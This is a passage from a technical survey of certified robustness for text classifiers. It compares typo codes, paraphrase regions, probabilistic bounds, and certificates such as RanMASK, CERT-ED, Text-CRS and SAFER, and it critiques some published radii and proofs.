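On SST-2 alone, the split groups reach 80.7%. Jones and colleagues compare this with 74.9% for Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, who report that figure for an adversarially trained network under the HotFlip attack. The exact robust accuracy of their certifiable network is 73.1%. The codes score higher than both networks, but part of the lead comes from BERT, and neither paper's typo set contains the other's.

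Codes can work even better when they are designed for the exact changes an attacker can make. If the attacker can reorder the inner letters of every word, each word can be encoded as its first letter, its inner letters in alphabetical order and its last letter, so that no reordering changes the code. With these codes, BERT's average robust accuracy is 81.4%, the same as its accuracy on unaltered text, while a simple attack reduces BERT's accuracy to 15.7% without them.

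### Typo sets written as programs

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) lets the user define the perturbation set as a list of transformations, each with a pattern to match, the permitted replacements and a maximum number of uses. One of its typo sets allows two swaps of neighbouring characters and two substitutions by adjacent keys. Others combine the substitutions with deletions, or with insertions of an adjacent key. No character may take part in two transformations, so the attacker cannot swap two letters and then replace one of them.

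Zhang and colleagues' training method, A3T, searches for harmful swaps, insertions and deletions and uses interval bounds for substitutions. Its worst-case estimate can be too low or too high, so it does not prove robustness. They instead measured robust accuracy by classifying every variant of each input, which required small perturbation sets. On SST-2, they allowed one use of each transformation. With one swap and one substitution, exact robust accuracy rose from 23.0% with normal training to 48.7% with A3T, while accuracy under the HotFlip attack alone was 57.1%.

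On AG News they allowed two swaps and two substitutions, but only within the first 30 or 35 characters of the article. The 86.8% they report therefore does not cover a typo in the second sentence. Without such a limit, up to four deletions and one substitution in a 300-character text produce more than 20 billion variants.

*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) later provided proofs for transformations written in the same language. Its method, ARC, relies on the fact that altered versions of a text with the same beginning leave an LSTM's memory in the same state at the end of that beginning. After each step, ARC records a range of possible memory values for each number of transformations used so far. When several sequences of changes reach the same step with the same number of transformations, it merges their ranges. Merging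 keeps the computation proportional to the length of the text, but combining a range of 1 to 2 with one of 10 to 12 gives 1 to 12, which includes many values that no altered text produces.

In principle the symbols can be characters, but the experiments cover only changes to whole words (deleting words like "the", duplicating words and replacing words with synonyms). How well ARC would do against typos is unknown. With up to two duplications and two synonym replacements on SST-2, ARC certified 55.4% of sentences, compared with an exact figure of 64.0%. With up to five of each, it still certified 41.7%, although the largest set contained about 10^10 texts.

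### Characters, words and tokens

Most current language models use a tokenizer to split text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Miserable" might be a single token, while "misreable", which is not in the vocabulary, might become "mis", "re" and "able". Swapping two letters would then replace one token with three, which is an edit distance of 3 in tokens.

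A certificate of radius 1 in tokens would not cover that typo, but it would cover replacing "miserable" with "delightful", which a certificate of radius 1 in characters would not. So neither guarantee implies the other, even though both have radius 1.

The unit therefore matters when reading published radii. *AdaptDel*, by Huang and colleagues, counts edits to the token sequence. *CluCERT* counts the positions at which two token sequences differ, so a typo that changes the number of tokens lies outside its perturbation set at any radius.

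If the units are whole words separated by spaces, a word-level edit-distance certificate can be converted into a guarantee against character edits. A typo inside a word changes one word. Adding a space splits a word in two, and removing one joins two words; each of these changes takes two word edits. One character edit therefore amounts to at most two word edits, so a certificate of radius 2 covers any single character edit. No equally small limit holds for tokenizers in general, because a typo can break a long word into many fragments.

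Tokenization also blocks the methods above. Jones and colleagues point out that BERT receives different numbers of tokens for different typos of the same word, so neither interval training nor the usual gradient-based adversarial training applies. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list tokenizers among the main obstacles to extending LipsLev to Transformers, because the extension would first require a limit on how much a character edit can change the tokens.

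### Spell checkers

Running a spell checker before classification does not guarantee robustness to typos, so a certificate can still be useful. Jones and colleagues tested this defence with a neural typo corrector that Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton published in 2019. On GLUE, the corrector lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text by eight points and left it at only 35.3% under attack. The attack was not a strong one, since it was limited to deletions for longer words.

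That corrector had a vocabulary of just 10,000 words, and a modern language model would probably repair far more typos. Jones and colleagues accept that a perfect corrector would be better than their codes, because it would preserve the difference between "at" and "about". But a corrector that uses context may correct one word differently because of a typo in the next, so the number of possible corrected texts grows too fast to check them all. The codes are less accurate as corrections, but they encode each word separately, which makes an exact calculation possible.

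A corrector can be used together with a certificate. With randomized smoothing, one could delete parts of the submitted text at random, correct and classify each copy, and certify the corrector and the classifier together. The certificate would hold even if the corrector made mistakes, and a good corrector might increase the margin of the vote over the copies.

Some typos also turn one English word into another, such as "your" into "tour" or "film" into "firm". A checker that looks for misspellings misses these errors because only the context can reveal them.

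## Paraphrases and other rewordings

An attacker who may reword a whole sentence can make changes that no synonym list or edit limit describes. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that is robust to word substitutions in "the movie was good". The classifier also labels "the film was nice" correctly, but this robustness does not guarantee a correct label for "an enjoyable thriller", which shares no words with the original.

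The two texts are four word edits apart, so an edit-distance certificate of radius 4 would cover the paraphrase. It would also cover every other text of up to four words, including "the movie was bad", which is one edit away. A classifier that tells good reviews from bad ones therefore can't have this certificate.

Sameness of meaning has no formal definition. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adequate mathematical models of semantic transformations do not yet exist. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, write that similarity of meaning is partly subjective and depends on context. Researchers therefore replace "all paraphrases" with something they can define, such as a list of generated rewordings, a template, a region in a vector space or a probability.

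### A list of generated rewordings

The simplest replacement is a finite list of paraphrases. A language model rewords the text, a filter removes versions with a different meaning, and the classifier runs on the rest. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses this method, with a second language model as the filter, to test guard models, which are classifiers that judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. A guard model is robust on an answer if its safety score stays on the same side of 0.5 for the answer and all its remaining paraphrases.

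Running the classifier on every paraphrase in a list gives an exact result for that list, whatever the classifier's size. The result doesn't cover paraphrases outside the list, and an attacker can generate more with a language model. It also depends on the filter that decides which rewordings count as paraphrases. If the filter passes a rewording that turns a safe answer into an unsafe one, a guard model that correctly labels the two answers differently fails the test.

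*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) also restricts its guarantee to a declared, finite family of texts, and adds a second family that should *not* be treated alike. The setting is a program that compares texts by their embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text. One family contains meaning-preserving edits, such as synonyms or a change from active to passive. The other contains meaning-changing edits, such as a negation or a different quantity. Let R²_inv be the largest squared distance from the original to a text in the first family, and R²_sig the smallest to a text in the second. The selective gap is

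Δ² = R²_sig − R²_inv.

If R²_inv is 0.3 and R²_sig is 0.5, any cut-off between them accepts all the listed rewordings and rejects all the listed changes of meaning. Adding texts to either list can never widen the gap, so it never makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. The list of meaning changes helps detect useless encoders. An encoder that maps every text to the same vector has a perfect R²_inv of 0, but its R²_sig is also 0.

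### Templates

A template can define many texts at once. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska use templates such as "This … movie is not … …", where the slots take a genre, an intensifier and a negative word. Three fillers per slot give 27 sentences, all with the same label. Because the sentences have the same length and the slots vary independently, the set has the same structure as a synonym set. Interval bounds could therefore certify a network on it, but La Malfa and Kwiatkowska measured only average accuracy.

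Such a certificate would not cover sentences of any other form. Even within the template, the label can be doubtful. For example, "this horror movie is not extremely boring" is labeled "positive", but many readers would not take it as praise.

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) developed a programming language for describing much larger sets. The user supplies a graph, for instance one whose nodes are questions and whose edges join questions with related meanings. The program picks a random part of the graph and inserts it into a template. These sets are usually too large to check in full, so the program samples from them and reports a probability.

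### Regions in sentence-embedding space

Sentence encoders are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. If a classifier provably gives one label throughout a region of the embedding space, it gives that label to every text whose vector falls in the region, whatever words the text contains.

Casadio and colleagues tried this on two tasks, recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and recognising medical queries. A fixed encoder from the BERT family produced the vectors and a small network classified them, so the verifier only had to check the small network.

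They drew a region around each sentence in several ways. A cube extends by the same amount in every direction from the sentence's vector. A fitted box encloses the vectors of the sentence and a few altered versions of it. Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites sentences, produced the altered versions of medical queries, while those of robot questions came from simple word changes such as a different tense. In the table, "proved" is the percentage of regions that a verifier called ERAN could certify for an ordinarily trained network. "Texts inside" is the percentage of altered test sentences, many of them with typos or word changes, whose vectors fall in at least one region, certified or not.

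| Region | Robot questions: proved | Texts inside | Medical queries: proved | Texts inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube of 0.005 | 88.67 | 1.95 | 97.86 | 0.09 |
| Cube of 0.05 | 0.00 | 38.47 | 5.00 | 28.49 |
| Fitted box | 1.80 | 47.67 | 50.09 | 28.74 |

The verifier certifies 98% of the small cubes around medical queries, but only 10 of the 11,209 altered queries fall inside them. The fitted boxes around medical queries contain hardly more altered texts than the large cubes, but the verifier certifies ten times as many boxes as cubes. With a more precise verifier, Marabou, and training on the worst points in each box, the share of certified boxes rose to 82.24% for medical queries and 45.12% for robot questions.

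In a second round, Casadio and colleagues asked the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase each sentence five times and mixed the results with typos and word changes. For the best network, Marabou certified 73.47% of the medical boxes, and the certified boxes contained 70.6% of the altered queries. For robot questions, the figures were 21.89% and 21.65%. The two figures in each pair are probably close because Casadio and colleagues counted the same altered sentences they had used to draw the boxes, and each box contains its own. If so, little can be inferred from the 70.6% about new paraphrases. The result also depends heavily on the encoder. With a larger one based on GPT, only 24.92% of the medical boxes were certifiable.

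The rephrasings were not always faithful. Two annotators each judged 50 per task and found that the original label still applied to 78% and 70% of the robot questions, and to 88% and 74% of the medical queries. Vicuna turned one question about whether the other party was human into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If a box includes that sentence, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier will give it the wrong label. Such errors were rare among the sentences tested, with at most 0.09% of the boxes containing one from the other class, but nobody had searched for sentences of the other class that would fall inside a box.

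The proof covers every vector in the region, but it does not establish which paraphrases have their vectors there, and an attacker can submit one that falls outside. Even without any search for weak points, the ordinary network recognised only 71.9% of the altered robot questions, compared with 91.3% of the originals. Training on the boxes raised recognition to 94.7% of the altered questions and 98.6% of the originals, but the share of flagged test sentences that were robot questions fell from 95.7% to 85.0%.

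### Regions in the last layer

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, apply the idea to a whole class of texts instead of the rewordings of a single text. They ran 10,000 toxic prompts through a guard model and drew boxes around the resulting vectors in its last hidden layer. After that layer, the network only computes a weighted sum and converts it into a score. Interval bounds are exact for a single weighted sum, so the network's depth does not matter, and they could test models as large as Llama-3.1-8B.

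Every set of boxes failed, whether the guard model was built on BERT, GPT-2 or Llama. Empty space in the boxes is one reason. Another is that some of the toxic prompts used to draw them scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds for flagging a prompt, so any region that includes those prompts must fail.

Kezins and colleagues then fitted bell-shaped distributions to the vectors and calculated the share of each distribution above the threshold, which was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These are shares of the fitted distributions, not of actual texts. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, even though some real prompts still score below 0.13. The change also cut BERT's accuracy on 200 test prompts from 90% to 70.5%.

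*Label Forensics* (2025) avoids the problem of vectors that match no text. It adds random noise to a sentence's embedding, decodes the result into text and classifies that text. It then searches for the largest noise level at which enough of the decoded texts, for example 70%, keep the original label. With that threshold, up to 30% of the samples within the resulting radius may change the label, so the radius is an estimate of typical behaviour and not a certified radius.

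### An error rate over a paraphrase generator

Another measure of robustness is how often a random rewording changes the label. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) define probabilistic local robustness in *Towards Robust LLMs* as the probability that a randomly altered input keeps its label. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call computing such proportions quantitative verification.

Suppose a generator produces n independent rewordings of a text and all of them keep the label. If the true error rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of

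p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 1,000 rewordings, the limit is 0.3%. When some rewordings fail, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Chaudhary and colleagues use, gives limits based on the same binomial reasoning.

A 0.3% limit on the error rate is much weaker than a worst-case certificate. If the generator can produce a million equally likely rewordings, up to 3,000 of them may change the label, and an attacker needs only one. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million samples without a failure. The limit also applies only to the generator that produced the samples. An attacker may use another language model or search for failures instead of drawing at random.

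Samples can be more conclusive about failures. Chaudhary and colleagues report with 95% confidence that the language model Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under one distribution of adversarial prompts. That lower limit shows that the set contains harmful prompts. If the sample contains no failures, however, the lower limit is zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out for harmful outputs, so the test doesn't show whether failures are rare or absent.

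Randomized smoothing also relies on samples, but its worst-case certificates depend on a proven limit on how much the vote can change between the original and any permitted text. If a language model generated the random versions, the proof would need a limit on how much the model's rewordings of the original, such as "the movie was good", could differ from its rewordings of any paraphrase the attacker might submit, such as "an enjoyable thriller". Sampling from the model does not provide that limit.

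Chaudhary and colleagues consider statistical guarantees the strongest attainable for deployed language models, because isolated failures are inevitable in such large input spaces. This claim is fair for the open-ended paraphrase methods covered here, but it is too strong for word edits, because smoothing needs only the model's outputs and so can be applied to deployed models.

Levy and colleagues estimate failure rates too small to show up in a limited sample. They generate up to 1,000 versions of a sentence by replacing random words with near neighbours in a vector space, so these are substitutions and not full paraphrases. They then fit a normal distribution to the runner-up label's confidence scores. The estimate is reliable only if the scores follow that distribution. On small networks outside language, where an exact calculation was possible, the method was off by at most 1%.

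*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that with typos, the scores often fail the test for a normal distribution, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. The estimates can still be good. In an exhaustive check of character changes, they were within 0.17 percentage points of the true values. The paper suggests switching to substitutions based on word vectors, which usually produce suitable scores. But that changes the perturbation set to suit the method, and a guarantee for word substitutions does not cover typos.

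*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the guarantee to a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction uses examples with known answers to decide how many candidates to return, so that the set includes the correct one in, say, 90% of cases. The new method accounts for paraphrases when scoring candidates, and on seven question-answering benchmarks it produced compact sets that were robust to rewording. The 90% is only an average over questions, and it requires the known examples and the future questions to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An attacker who chooses the most damaging wording would generally violate this condition.

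### Semantic robustness

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska argue that robustness to substitutions covers too little of language to be the central notion of robustness. Rare words and constructions together make up much of ordinary text, and replacing one word at a time does not cover them. They propose defining robustness in terms of linguistic phenomena instead.

Their definition starts from an oracle, an ideal judge that solves the task correctly and rejects texts that do not belong to it. For film reviews, it would reject a recipe for risotto. A linguistic rule R turns a text s into a set S′ of new texts, all of which the oracle accepts. Let p be the classifier's performance on the task and p′ its performance on the new texts. The classifier is locally semantically robust for R and s, with tolerance τ, if

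average of p′ over S′ ≥ p − τ.

Global semantic robustness requires this for the texts of a whole test set.

A rewording rule may change the correct label. "Shallow negation", for instance, turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good". The classifier should then change its answer, but a certificate requires the answer to stay the same.

The condition also applies to average performance. With p = 0.90 and τ = 0.05, a classifier passes if it scores 0.85 on the new texts, even if an attacker can easily find the ones it gets wrong. It has to be right on every text the rule can produce only when p = 1 and τ = 0. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska present substitution robustness as a special case of their notion, but on the same set of texts, their notion is weaker than substitution robustness at any positive tolerance.

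### Interval training on difficult sentences

To test the argument, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska compared interval-trained networks with ordinary ones on negation, mixed sentiment (such as a film that is bad despite a good actor) and sarcasm. They trained 20 small networks of each type on SST-2. Interval training made the networks resist any shift of the word vectors by up to ε in each coordinate, with ε = 0.001 or 0.01. Each cell gives average accuracy in per cent, first on sentences from their templates and then on difficult sentences that Barnes and colleagues collected in 2019.

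| Phenomenon and network | Ordinary | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, fully connected | 40.3 / 63.0 | 38.5 / 64.6 | 42.5 / 61.5 |
| Negation, convolutional | 37.5 / 45.5 | 49.5 / 50.8 | 47.2 / 43.2 |
| Mixed sentiment, fully connected | 47.1 / 69.8 | 29.2 / 72.1 | 28.2 / 70.7 |
| Mixed sentiment, convolutional | 47.6 / 55.1 | 54.0 / 45.9 | 44.9 / 55.1 |
| Sarcasm, fully connected | 51.4 / 71.3 | 43.3 / 55.8 | 44.1 / 52.2 |
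| Sarcasm, convolutional | 48.0 / 30.7 | 63.5 / 57.8 | 16.5 / 15.9 |

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska conclude that interval training gives comparable or worse results on all three phenomena, but the table shows statistically significant gains of 12 and 10 points for the convolutional networks on the negation templates. Even with these gains, the networks did only about as well as guessing between two equally common labels.

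The convolutional networks also gained 16 and 27 points on sarcasm at ε = 0.001, but their accuracy varied too much for these gains to be meaningful, with standard deviations of 40 and 36 points. Individual networks may have given nearly every sentence the same label, which would produce very high or very low scores if most sarcastic reviews are negative. On mixed sentiment, the fully connected networks lost about 18 points on the templates but gained slightly on the collected sentences, so the loss may be specific to the templates.

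These networks are also poor stand-ins for the certified models the argument is about. The word vectors span a distance of about 3.17, so a shift of 0.01 is unlikely to turn one word into another. Jia and colleagues, by contrast, trained on boxes that contained up to eight real substitutes for each word. So the experiment does not show how a network certified on synonym lists would handle difficult sentences.

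Negation and sarcasm test whether a classifier reads hard sentences correctly, which a robustness certificate does not guarantee. They do not test whether its answer stays the same under paraphrase. A network that ignores "not" and judges by words like "good" and "boring" will misread most negated reviews, which would explain accuracies below 50%, but it could still give the same answer to every paraphrase of an ordinary review.

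Other changes had larger or more consistent effects than interval training. BERT, with no robust training, reached 79% on the negation templates, 70% on mixed sentiment and about 85% on sarcasm, although its 90% accuracy on SST-2 was no better than the small networks'. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect this is due to its extensive pre-training on unlabelled text. Adding difficult sentences to the training data raised LSTMs from 48% to 64% on negation, but lowered them from 56% to 48% on sarcasm.

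The argument that synonym certificates do not cover paraphrases does not depend on these results. Certifiable training might still make a network's predictions more stable under paraphrase. One could test this by rewording test reviews without changing their labels, then comparing how often predictions change in networks certified on synonym lists and in ordinary networks of similar accuracy.

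## Comparing certificates that cover different sets of texts

SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews against its own synonym list, and CISS certified 76.45% against a broader one. SAFER's higher figure does not establish that it is more robust, because the two proofs cover different texts. A reader can rank two certified accuracies if the perturbation sets are identical, if one set contains the other, or if a common metric applies to both.

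### Identical sets and nested sets

Fewer methods cover identical sets of texts than readers might assume from results tables. Two methods may share a synonym list and still cover different texts, for example because only one of them limits the number of replaced words. A direct comparison also requires the same kind of guarantee. In their image experiment, Zargarbashi and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 35.0% for a verification method beside their own results, but they warn against comparing the two directly. The verification proof holds for each image, whereas theirs limits an average over images. When both the sets and the kind of guarantee match, a higher certified accuracy means that more correct predictions come with a proof, but it does not show whether the improvement comes from the classifier or the proof.

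When one set of texts contains another, we can rank classifiers certified on different sets only if the one certified on the larger set has the higher certified accuracy. Suppose classifier A has 70% certified accuracy on the larger set and classifier B has 65% on the smaller one. A's proofs also hold on the smaller set, so A has at least 70% there and ranks above B. If A had only 60% on the larger set, we couldn't rank them, because A might still exceed 65% on the smaller set.

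The texts within r edits of an input include all those within r substitutions, so an edit-distance certificate covers every text that a Hamming certificate of the same radius does. CERT-ED's edit-distance radius can therefore be compared with RanMASK's Hamming radius when CERT-ED's is at least as large, although Huang and colleagues call the two incomparable because the distances differ. With 90% of the words removed or masked, both methods have a median radius of 2 on IMDB, so the typical CERT-ED certificate covers everything the typical RanMASK certificate does, as well as insertions and deletions. On AG News at the same rate, RanMASK has the larger radius, and neither certificate covers all the texts that the other does.

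Containment can also be used to compare certificates that count edits in different units. LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, certifies 38.80% of AG News texts against one character edit. CERT-ED has a median radius of two words on AG News when it deletes 80% of the words, so at least half of its predictions have a radius of two or more. At most 6.7% of its predictions are wrong, which leaves at least 43% that are correct and certified against two word edits. Since one character edit amounts to at most two word edits, at least 43% are also certified against any single character edit.

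CERT-ED has higher certified accuracy than LipsLev on LipsLev's own perturbation set. However, it needs a much larger network and thousands of classifications per text, while LipsLev needs only one pass. CERT-ED's guarantee also holds with 95% confidence, whereas LipsLev's holds with certainty.

### Balls of vectors and the words inside them

Some certificates cover a ball in the space of word vectors, meaning every point within a distance ε of the original text. Only a few of those points represent real words. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska call a classifier continuously robust if its label is the same throughout the ball, and discretely robust if its label is the same at the points in the ball that correspond to real texts. Continuous robustness therefore implies discrete robustness, but the converse is false.

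In a hypothetical one-dimensional space, "good" lies at 1.0, "nice" lies at 2.0, and there is no word between them. A classifier labels every point "positive" except those between 1.4 and 1.6. It classifies both words correctly, but any ball around "good" that reaches "nice" also includes the misclassified points. No radius above 0.4 can be certified, and a ball of radius 0.4 around "good" contains no other word. A failed proof over a ball is therefore weak evidence against robustness to real word replacements, and a successful proof may not cover any replacements.

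In more dimensions, a small pocket of bad points also makes the certificate exclude safe words that lie in other directions, because the ball has to stop growing as soon as it touches the pocket.

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, study the largest ball on which the label stays constant. Computing its radius exactly is NP-hard, so they compute lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they enclose the outputs of each layer between linear functions. This proves that the label stays constant within that bound. For the upper bound, they search for a real word of a suitable grammatical type that changes the label, because the safe radius can't exceed the distance to that word.

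The table gives the average bounds for replacing a single word, using 50-dimensional GloVe vectors. Each bound is a fraction of the diameter of the vector space. NEWS is a collection of short news items in seven classes.

| Data | Lower bound | Upper bound | Words with a damaging substitute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.018 | 0.951 | 5.1 |
| AG News | 0.005 | 0.898 | 10.8 |
| SST | 0.007 | 0.646 | 37.4 |
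| NEWS | 0.001 | 0.679 | 34.0 |

Most of the large gap between the bounds comes from how La Malfa and colleagues treat words for which their search finds no damaging substitute. They enter the whole diameter as the upper bound for these words. On SST, this happens for 62.6% of the words, which contribute 0.626 to the average of 0.646. The other words must then have an average upper bound of about 0.05, and the same calculation gives 0.04 to 0.06 on the other three datasets. For SST words with a known damaging substitute, the upper bound is therefore closer to seven times the lower bound than to ninety times.

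When the radius of a ball certificate exceeds the diameter of the word-vector space, the ball contains every word, so the certificate covers every possible substitution at that position. La Malfa and colleagues found such cases among IMDB reviews, using vectors with only ten dimensions. In these cases, any other word could replace the original without changing the label, which is the same guarantee that RanMASK gives for a single changed position.

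Below that threshold, radii from different vector spaces are hard to compare. On SST, the average lower bound falls from 0.278 of the diameter with 5-dimensional word vectors to 0.002 with 100-dimensional ones. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that models with low-dimensional vectors are more robust. But both the network and the positions of the words change with the number of dimensions, so a ball of radius 0.278 in one space may contain more or fewer words than a ball of radius 0.002 in the other. Comparing the number of real words inside each ball would be fairer.

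### Text-CRS: moving and replacing vectors

Text-CRS puts four kinds of word edit into one mathematical form. It pads every text to a fixed length n with blank vectors and describes each edit as a replacement of vectors, a change in their order, or both. To delete "very" from "a very good film", for example, it replaces the vector for "very" with a blank and moves the blank to the end. The blank moves two positions, and "good" and "film" each move one position toward the start, so the total movement is 4.

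Zhang and colleagues use different random noise for each edit:

| Edit | Representation | Noise | What the radius measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | A synonym's vector replaces the original | Random synonyms, with close ones more likely | Sum of synonym ranks |
| Reordering | Vectors change places | Random shuffling | Total positions moved |
| Insertion | New words overwrite the last vectors, then move into place | Shuffling and Gaussian noise | Positions moved, and distance between vectors |
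| Deletion | Blanks replace words, then move to the end | Shuffling and random blanking | Positions moved, and number of blanks |

For substitution, Text-CRS ranks the synonyms of a word by similarity and makes each successive rank less likely by a factor of e^−ε. With a and b as in CERT-ED's certificate (the limits on the two leading vote shares), the certified sum of ranks is the larger of

(1/2ε) × ln(a/b) and −(1/ε) × ln(1 − a + b).

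A radius of 200 on a 50-word text allows the attacker to replace every word with any of its four closest synonyms. It equally allows a single word to change into its 200th synonym, if the list is that long. The reordering radius is

λ(a − b),

where λ grows with the range of the shuffling.

These radii have no common unit, which matters for the headline result, a certified accuracy of 81.7% averaged over five attacks. Zhang and colleagues attacked undefended LSTM and BERT models on AG News, IMDB and Amazon reviews, kept the altered texts that the models misclassified, and applied Text-CRS to 500 of these texts per attack. Average certified accuracy was 88.0% on texts from a substitution attack, 86.9% for reordering, 79.3% and 77.1% for two insertion attacks, and 77.1% for deletion.

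The noise varied with the attack, so no single classifier with a single perturbation set achieved that average. To match it in practice, a defender would have to know the kind of edit in advance. Zhang and colleagues also tested the insertion noise against all five attacks, which avoids this problem, and the average was 78.1%. Both averages are percentages of texts that had already fooled another model, not of ordinary test texts.

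Text-CRS's reported 64% improvement over SAFER is a difference in percentage points, and it depends on how one scores edits that SAFER was not designed to cover. SAFER reached 86.5% on the substitution attack and was given zero on the other four, for a mean of 17.3%. Text-CRS leads by 1.5 points on substitution, the one attack that both methods certify. Replacing the zeros with SAFER's uncertified accuracy reduces the overall lead to 5.5 points.

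Zhang and colleagues also compare the methods on unaltered test texts, using the same synonym lists and noise sizes for SAFER and Text-CRS. They report that Text-CRS performs best in every setting, but their table has two exceptions. SAFER is ahead by 0.2 points for an LSTM on Amazon reviews, and CISS is ahead by 5.2 points for BERT on IMDB at the highest noise level.

Text-CRS and SAFER certificates cover different sets of texts even when they use the same synonym list. The Text-CRS procedure returns a prediction with a radius once the top label's share of the vote provably exceeds one half. If the vote is close, the radius can be smaller than 1, too small to allow even one replacement by the closest synonym. SAFER, as Ye and colleagues defined it, has to cover every combination of listed synonyms. If any positive radius counts as certified, as the procedure suggests, Text-CRS has to meet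 a weaker requirement than SAFER on the same list.

### From Text-CRS radii to edit distance

Huang and colleagues wanted to compare Text-CRS with CERT-ED and therefore asked how many arbitrary deletions its radii cover. The worst case is deleting the first r words of a text with no padding. Each of the r blanks then moves n − r positions to the end, and each of the n − r remaining words moves forward by r. The total movement is

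r(n − r) + (n − r)r = 2r(n − r).

For one deletion from a 38-word text, this is 2 × 1 × 37 = 74. The radius formula λ(a − b) cannot exceed λ, and Huang and colleagues take n as the largest possible λ, so the most that Text-CRS can certify is 38. The requirement for a single deletion, 2(n − 1) ≤ n, holds only if n is at most 2. They conclude that the certified edit distance is zero for anything longer. (Text-CRS's table of noise settings implies that λ is only n/2 under full shuffling, which would lower the limit to 19.)

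Their proposition is that a reordering radius of 2r(n − r) is enough to cover every set of r deletions. A smaller radius is not enough if the text fills all n positions and no word occurs twice, because there is then only one way to blank a word and rearrange the rest into the shortened text. In other cases, Text-CRS covers more than the conclusion suggests.

Padding makes a large difference. Suppose the 38-word text sits in a frame of 256 positions. The blank that replaces the first word only has to move to position 38, where the existing padding begins, so the total is still 74, but the limit on the radius is now 256. The certificate covers one deletion anywhere in the text if a − b exceeds 0.29, and a unanimous vote covers three deletions, which need a radius of 210.

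Whether a certificate covers a deletion also depends on the deleted word's position. Deleting word j from an unpadded 38-word text requires a movement of 2(38 − j), so a radius of 38 covers deleting any one of the last 19 words but not any of the first 19.

A more basic objection is that the limit of n comes from the formula, not the classifier. For insertions and deletions, Text-CRS shuffles the whole text in every noisy copy. Any two orderings of the same words then produce the same random copies with the same probabilities, so reordering cannot affect the vote and only the blanked words matter. Zhang and colleagues use this fact in their proof for combined edits, but not in their reordering radius.

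A sound deletion certificate then follows from the argument behind CERT-ED's radius for insertions. If the noise blanks each word with probability p, it blanks all r deleted words in a share p^r of the original's copies, and these match the copies of the shortened text. The runner-up has at most b/p^r of the vote among them, so with two labels the prediction is safe as long as

b / p^r < 0.5.

With b = 0.01 and p = 0.7, the highest rate in the experiments, this covers ten deletions. The classifier can therefore have a useful deletion certificate even when the conversion gives zero.

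Zhang and colleagues publish a different formula for the number of deletions, and it can certify a wrong prediction. In their formula, z is the largest number of blanks whose probability is at most b. The formula certifies δ deletions if C(z, δ), the number of ways to choose δ of the z blanks, is at most a/b. In a simple example, the text is "very good", p = 0.3, and the classifier answers "positive" whenever a copy contains "good". Then a = 0.7, b = 0.3 and a/b = 2.33. Two blanks have a probability of 0.09, so z = 2. Since C(2, 1) = 2 is less than 2.33, the formula certifies one deletion. Yet deleting "good" leaves "very", which the classifier never labels positive. The published proof is wrong because it counts copies that still show the deleted word, which the shortened text cannot produce. The bound b/p^r gives 0.3/0.3 = 1 here, so it correctly gives no certificate.

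Huang and colleagues' objection is stronger for insertions. An inserted word can be any word, so its vector may lie far from that of the word it displaces. They find that the published Gaussian radii are smaller than the greatest distance between two word vectors, so the radii do not guarantee robustness to one arbitrary insertion, even if reordering uses up none of the radius. A radius at least as large as that distance is also a sufficient but not a necessary condition, since an insertion may not involve the two most distant words.

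Zhang and colleagues report that Text-CRS, with a radius of 2 in BERT's vector space, withstands only about 53% of random insertions drawn from the five nearest words and about 11% of those drawn from the fifty nearest. This guarantee covers inserting only some similar words, and CERT-ED's radii would not describe or measure it.

Text-CRS appeared before this criticism, so its remarks on shuffling are not a reply to it. In the later AdaptDel paper, Huang and colleagues write more cautiously that such certificates "typically fail" to cover edit-distance changes of any size. That wording fits the published radii better than a claim that the radius is always zero.

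### Counting the texts a certificate covers

When neither set contains the other, one can still compare their sizes. Huang and colleagues define certified cardinality as the number of different texts that a certificate covers. For up to r substitutions in a text of n words, with a vocabulary of V words, it is

Σ C(n, i) × (V − 1)^i, summed over i from 0 to r.

In a text of n words, there are C(n, i) ways to choose i positions to change, and each can take any of the V − 1 other words in the vocabulary, which gives C(n, i)(V − 1)^i texts with exactly i substitutions. For 38 words, up to two substitutions and a vocabulary of 50,265, the largest term is 703 × 50,264² ≈ 1.78 × 10^12. The other terms add about two million, so the total is about 10^12.25 texts.

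That is also the median that Huang and colleagues report for RanMASK on AG News when it masks 80% of the words. The table gives the median radius and the exponent of the median count, at the rate that paper highlights for each dataset. The counts for CERT-ED are lower bounds, typically too low by about a factor of ten.

| Dataset and rate | RanMASK: radius | RanMASK: count | CERT-ED: radius | CERT-ED: count |
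|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 80% | 2 | 10^12.25 | 2 | 10^12.65 |
| IMDB, 90% | 2 | 10^14.02 | 2 | 10^14.49 |
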